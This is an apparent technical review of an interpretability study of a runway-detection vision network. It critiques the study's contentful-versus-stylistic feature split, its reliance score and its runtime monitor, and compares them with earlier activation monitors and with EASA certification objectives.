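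Splitting the atoms at the median always labels half of them contentful and half stylistic, even in a network with hardly any runway features, so the split can't show that the network separates the two kinds. The evidence for that separation is a set of images in which Valentin and colleagues show the patches that most strongly activate four atoms of each kind. The contentful atoms respond to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the stylistic ones to textures and rendering artefacts. This is encouraging, but it covers only eight of the 512 atoms, from a selection the team describes as "slightly curated".

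Something common to all four sources is also not necessarily part of a runway. Valentin and colleagues point out that if the sources share an artefact, such as clear skies, atoms that respond to it will count as contentful. This problem applies to LARD v2, because Bougacha's team restricted the dataset to optimal weather, which is all that some of their image sources can show. The four sources are not fully independent either. ArcGIS and Bing Maps both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, and runway detectors trained on one work reasonably well on the other.

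The painted square illustrates the problem. The team excluded its patch from the analysis so that no atom would learn to represent it. However, the last stage scores every patch by the same rule, so it can select the left runway over the right one only if earlier layers have already passed the square's colour to the patches that show the runways. Some atoms may well carry this information. They would be active at similar rates in all four sources and count as contentful, although they respond to a mark in the corner of the picture. The developers added this mark deliberately, but a stray mark from their own image processing, the kind of artefact in the sky that an assessor would worry about, could pass as content in the same way.

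### How much the answer relies on content

The second half of the condition is that the network's answers depend mostly on contentful atoms. For this, Valentin and colleagues gave each atom $d_j$ a reliance score:

$$\text{score}_j = \|W d_j\| \times \mathbb{E}\,|x_j|$$

The first factor measures how strongly the weights of the last stage respond to the atom's direction, for all four corners together. The second is the atom's average strength over all patches, including those where it is inactive. In the pretrained network, contentful atoms have 82 per cent of the total score. The paper's abstract calls this "almost all", which overstates the share, since stylistic atoms have nearly a fifth.

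The comparison with the network trained from scratch is more damaging. Its share is 80 per cent, and over five training runs of each network, the difference in share is well within the variation from run to run. Yet the two networks perform very differently on new images, with mean errors of 4.4 and 7.4 pixels, even though they fit their training images about equally well. If reliance on content is what makes a network generalise, their scores should have differed clearly too. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't explain the gap, though they still suggest that the focus on content explains why both networks do well.

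It is also unclear what share would be normal. Half the atoms are contentful, but the baseline need not be 50 per cent, because the score also rises with how active an atom is. If the average contentful atom were four times as active as the average stylistic one, a last stage that responded equally to every atom would give content a share of 80 per cent.

A difference of this kind is plausible, because the way the team sorted the atoms tends to favour common ones. An atom active in 19, 20, 20 and 21 per cent of patches has a CV of 0.035. An atom active in 0, 1, 1 and 2 per cent has a CV of 0.71, although its rates vary by the same number of percentage points. The team could settle the question by recalculating the share with the first factor set to 1 for every atom. A result of 60 per cent would mean that the last stage has a real preference for content, while 82 per cent would mean that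 it has none. The paper doesn't give this figure.

The reliance score can be high even for an atom that has no effect on the answer. Softmax depends only on the differences between patches, so adding the same amount to all 256 patch scores for a corner does not move the predicted corner. An atom that is equally strong in every patch does exactly this. Such atoms may not be rare, because the dictionary has no constant term and one or more atoms probably have to represent whatever all patches have in common. These atoms would also tend to be equally common in all four sources, so they could account for some of the 82 per cent.

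Ablation would avoid both problems. An engineer could subtract one atom's contribution from the activations of all patches, rerun the last stage and measure how far the corners move. The last stage applies only 1,536 weights, so testing all 512 atoms would take little compute. The team did no ablation and lists it as future work. Even then, ablation would measure only an atom's effect on the final step. Every earlier layer mixes information between patches, so an atom whose strongest patches show threshold bars might be responding partly to something elsewhere in the image.

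LARD v2 also offers a way to test the score. Bougacha and colleagues trained runway detectors on single image sources and found that the one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all others. Researchers could train a corner-finding network the same way and calculate its reliance on content. If a network known to depend on one simulator's style still scored about 80 per cent, the score would be worthless as evidence. If it scored 50, the 82 per cent would begin to count as evidence.

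### A monitor for missing features

Valentin and colleagues also built a monitor that decides, for each image, whether to trust the reported corners. It first combines the patch activations into a single list of 384 numbers, giving the most weight to the patches that determined the corners. It then describes this list with eight atoms and notes which of the 512 are active. With $a_j = 1$ for an active atom and 0 for an inactive one, it estimates the probability that the image is usable as

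$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}, \qquad t = b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j, \qquad b \le 0,\ \beta_j \ge 0$$

Because $b$ can't be positive and the weights $\beta_j$ can't be negative, the monitor's confidence in an image is at most 50 per cent when no atoms are active, and each active atom can only raise it. For example, suppose $b$ is −2 and three atoms each have a weight of 1.5. The confidence is 12 per cent with no active atoms, 38 per cent with one, 73 per cent with two and 92 per cent with all three. A penalty during fitting sets most weights to zero, so only a few atoms affect the result.

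In the version described, 34 of the 512 atoms have a weight above zero, and the monitor reaches an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect monitor would give 1.

The monitor's false-alarm rate depends on where the developer sets the threshold, so it cannot be determined from the AUROC alone. If the scores of good and bad images followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 that rejected 5 per cent of good images would catch about 80 per cent of the bad ones. If it rejected only 1 per cent, it would catch about 56 per cent. The real curves may look different, but an AUROC of 0.96 is less reassuring than it sounds for a system that processes many images on every approach.

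The "bad" images were also easy to recognise. The team made them by cropping the original pictures so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The monitor therefore learned to tell pictures that contain the runway from pictures that don't. That would be useful if the earlier stage cropped the wrong part of the camera image. But Valentin and colleagues designed the monitor for a harder case, in which an image looks valid and the network answers confidently without having found the features it needs. They didn't test that case, though they could have checked whether the monitor rejects the test images with the largest corner errors.

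A test of this kind would match the original meaning of "out-of-model-scope" detection, the team's name for its approach. The team presents the notion as new, but Guérin, Delmas and colleagues had already used the name in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). They defined a network's scope as the inputs on which it is correct, so a monitor succeeds if it rejects the network's actual errors. They were arguing against the more common practice of testing whether a monitor recognises unusual images.

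In one of their examples, an image classifier was right on 94 per cent of ordinary pictures and on 80 per cent after the researchers had brightened them considerably. A monitor that accepted every ordinary picture and rejected every brightened one would discard mostly correct answers and let through wrong answers on 6 per cent of the ordinary pictures. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same definition and notes that even training data often contain images the network gets wrong. For Valentin and colleagues, by contrast, an image is out of scope when the contentful features are absent. Nobody has measured whether these are the images the network gets wrong.

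Of the 34 atoms that the monitor uses, 78 per cent are contentful, which the team compares with 50 per cent for a random choice. As with the reliance score, the fair baseline may be higher, because the penalty favours atoms that are active in many images, and those may be contentful more often for the reason given above.

The monitor also cannot detect unwanted features, because no atom can lower its confidence. It can detect only that a wanted feature is missing. If the network found the threshold bars but a compression artefact also shifted a predicted corner sideways, the monitor would accept the image.

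### Earlier monitors of hidden activations

Researchers have monitored hidden layers for years without trying to name what the activations represent. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded which rectifier units in a late layer were on or off for every training image that the network classified correctly, and grouped these patterns by class. In operation, the monitor raises a warning if an image's pattern isn't in the set for the class the network assigns to it.

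A monitor that accepts only exact matches raises too many warnings, so the researchers also accepted patterns that differ from a recorded one in a few units. If 101 is recorded and one difference is allowed, then 001, 111 and 100 are accepted too. The table gives their results for a network that misreads 1.19 per cent of handwritten digits. The last two columns can be calculated from the others and this error rate.

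| Units allowed to differ | Images flagged | Flagged images the network got wrong | Share of all errors caught | Share of correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng and colleagues highlight the last row, where the monitor gives no warning 99.4 per cent of the time and nearly a third of its warnings are justified, but it misses five out of six errors. Results were better for a monitor of stop signs in a network that classifies traffic signs. With three differences allowed, it flagged 4.58 per cent of images, and the network was wrong on more than half of those.

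They also argue that such a monitor is relatively easy to certify, because any pattern it reports as unseen really is unseen. This is an advantage over a statistical score, but an assessor cares whether the network's answer is wrong, and an unseen pattern is only weak evidence of that.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, recorded the range of each unit's values instead of whether the unit was on or off, so their method also works for units that aren't rectifiers. In their example, two units take values from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the training images of one class. These ranges form a box. Activations of (0.02, 0.35) lie inside it, so the monitor accepts the classification, while (0.2, 0.35) lies outside and triggers a warning. The monitor stores only two numbers per unit for each box and adds almost nothing to the running time.

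A box also contains combinations of values that no training image produced. Mangal and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to prove statements about concepts. Henzinger and colleagues reduce it by grouping the activations of each class into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each cluster. They distinguish two causes of false warnings. If the activations lie just outside a box, the developer can enlarge it. If they lie far outside, the network has processed the image in a way it never did in training, and the developer needs more data.

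Later monitors refine these ideas. The monitor in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also records activations from images the network got wrong, so it has examples of failure to compare with. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a team from universities and industry used on-off patterns to build detectors of unusual inputs that outperformed other techniques. The team set the threshold for "on" separately, using the data, instead of fixing it at zero.

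Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied several kinds of monitor to the first stage of a landing aid, which finds the runway in the camera image. They sort monitors by the threat each one addresses. Fog during an approach, for example, would violate the operational design domain. An unusual runway surface might lie within that domain but be unlike anything in the training data. The network might also fail on an ordinary image, which only a monitor of its internal states or outputs could detect. They call rules about neuron values "opaque and uninformative from a system safety perspective". A pilot or an investigator would learn nothing from a report that unit 217 had left its usual range.

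### What a name adds

Naming the atoms could address this objection. Like the monitor by Cheng's team, Valentin and colleagues' monitor checks a pattern of on/off entries, but in theirs each entry has a possible meaning. Valentin and colleagues say their monitor can report which features were missing when it rejected an image. An investigator who learned that the network had missed the threshold markings on several approaches to the same airport might send someone to inspect the paint there.

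Their monitor can't yet do this reliably. It describes each image with only eight atoms, so at least 26 of its 34 atoms are always missing, even on a perfect approach. An investigator can learn little from a list of 26 missing features unless somebody has worked out which ones should have been there at that distance and in that light. Some features may also be present but left out of the description. If the patches around the four corners involve 20 atoms between them, the description has to omit 12. The atoms' names may also be wrong, since an atom named for threshold markings can fail to respond to markings that another atom has absorbed.

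### What EASA means by a situation representation

Valentin and colleagues present their work as a response to EASA's guidance, which they read as requiring developers to monitor the input, the output and the model's internal "situation representation" during operation. They take this representation to mean the activations in the model's hidden layers. For the input and output, they cite EXP-05, EXP-06 and EXP-07, which do call for monitoring. For the situation representation, they cite HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05.

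Those objectives are about teamwork between a system and its user, so HF-01 wouldn't apply to the runway network alone. Under HF-03, the system should be able to share situation awareness with its user. Under HF-05, it should recognise when a strategy is "suboptimal" and argue for a better one, and EASA expects it to monitor the situation and the user's actions to do this. None of the three requires monitoring a network's activations. The runway network also has no situation representation in EASA's sense, because it processes one still image, has no information about the crew and predicts nothing.

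A weaker connection is that a virtual co-pilot might assess the situation partly from the corners that a runway network outputs, so errors in the corners would make its assessment wrong. But that is a reason to check the network's output, which already has its own objectives.

The analysis fits better under EXP-02 and EXP-03, the objectives on explaining a model to engineers and authorities. The pictures of atoms closely resemble one of the item-level methods EASA gives as examples there. As tested, the monitor belongs under EXP-05, because the network was never meant to receive images without a runway.

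An assessor would most need a statement of what the network ought to contain, and the work does not yet provide one. The team's first listed next step is a formal specification of which atoms should be contentful for a given task. The team also plans to analyze how much the dictionary covers and check whether the same atoms come back when the network is retrained. So far it has studied one task and one architecture. It plans to combine the monitor with bounds on the error of the estimated pose, which would let a landing aid reject an image either because the runway's features are missing or because the position calculated from them is too uncertain.
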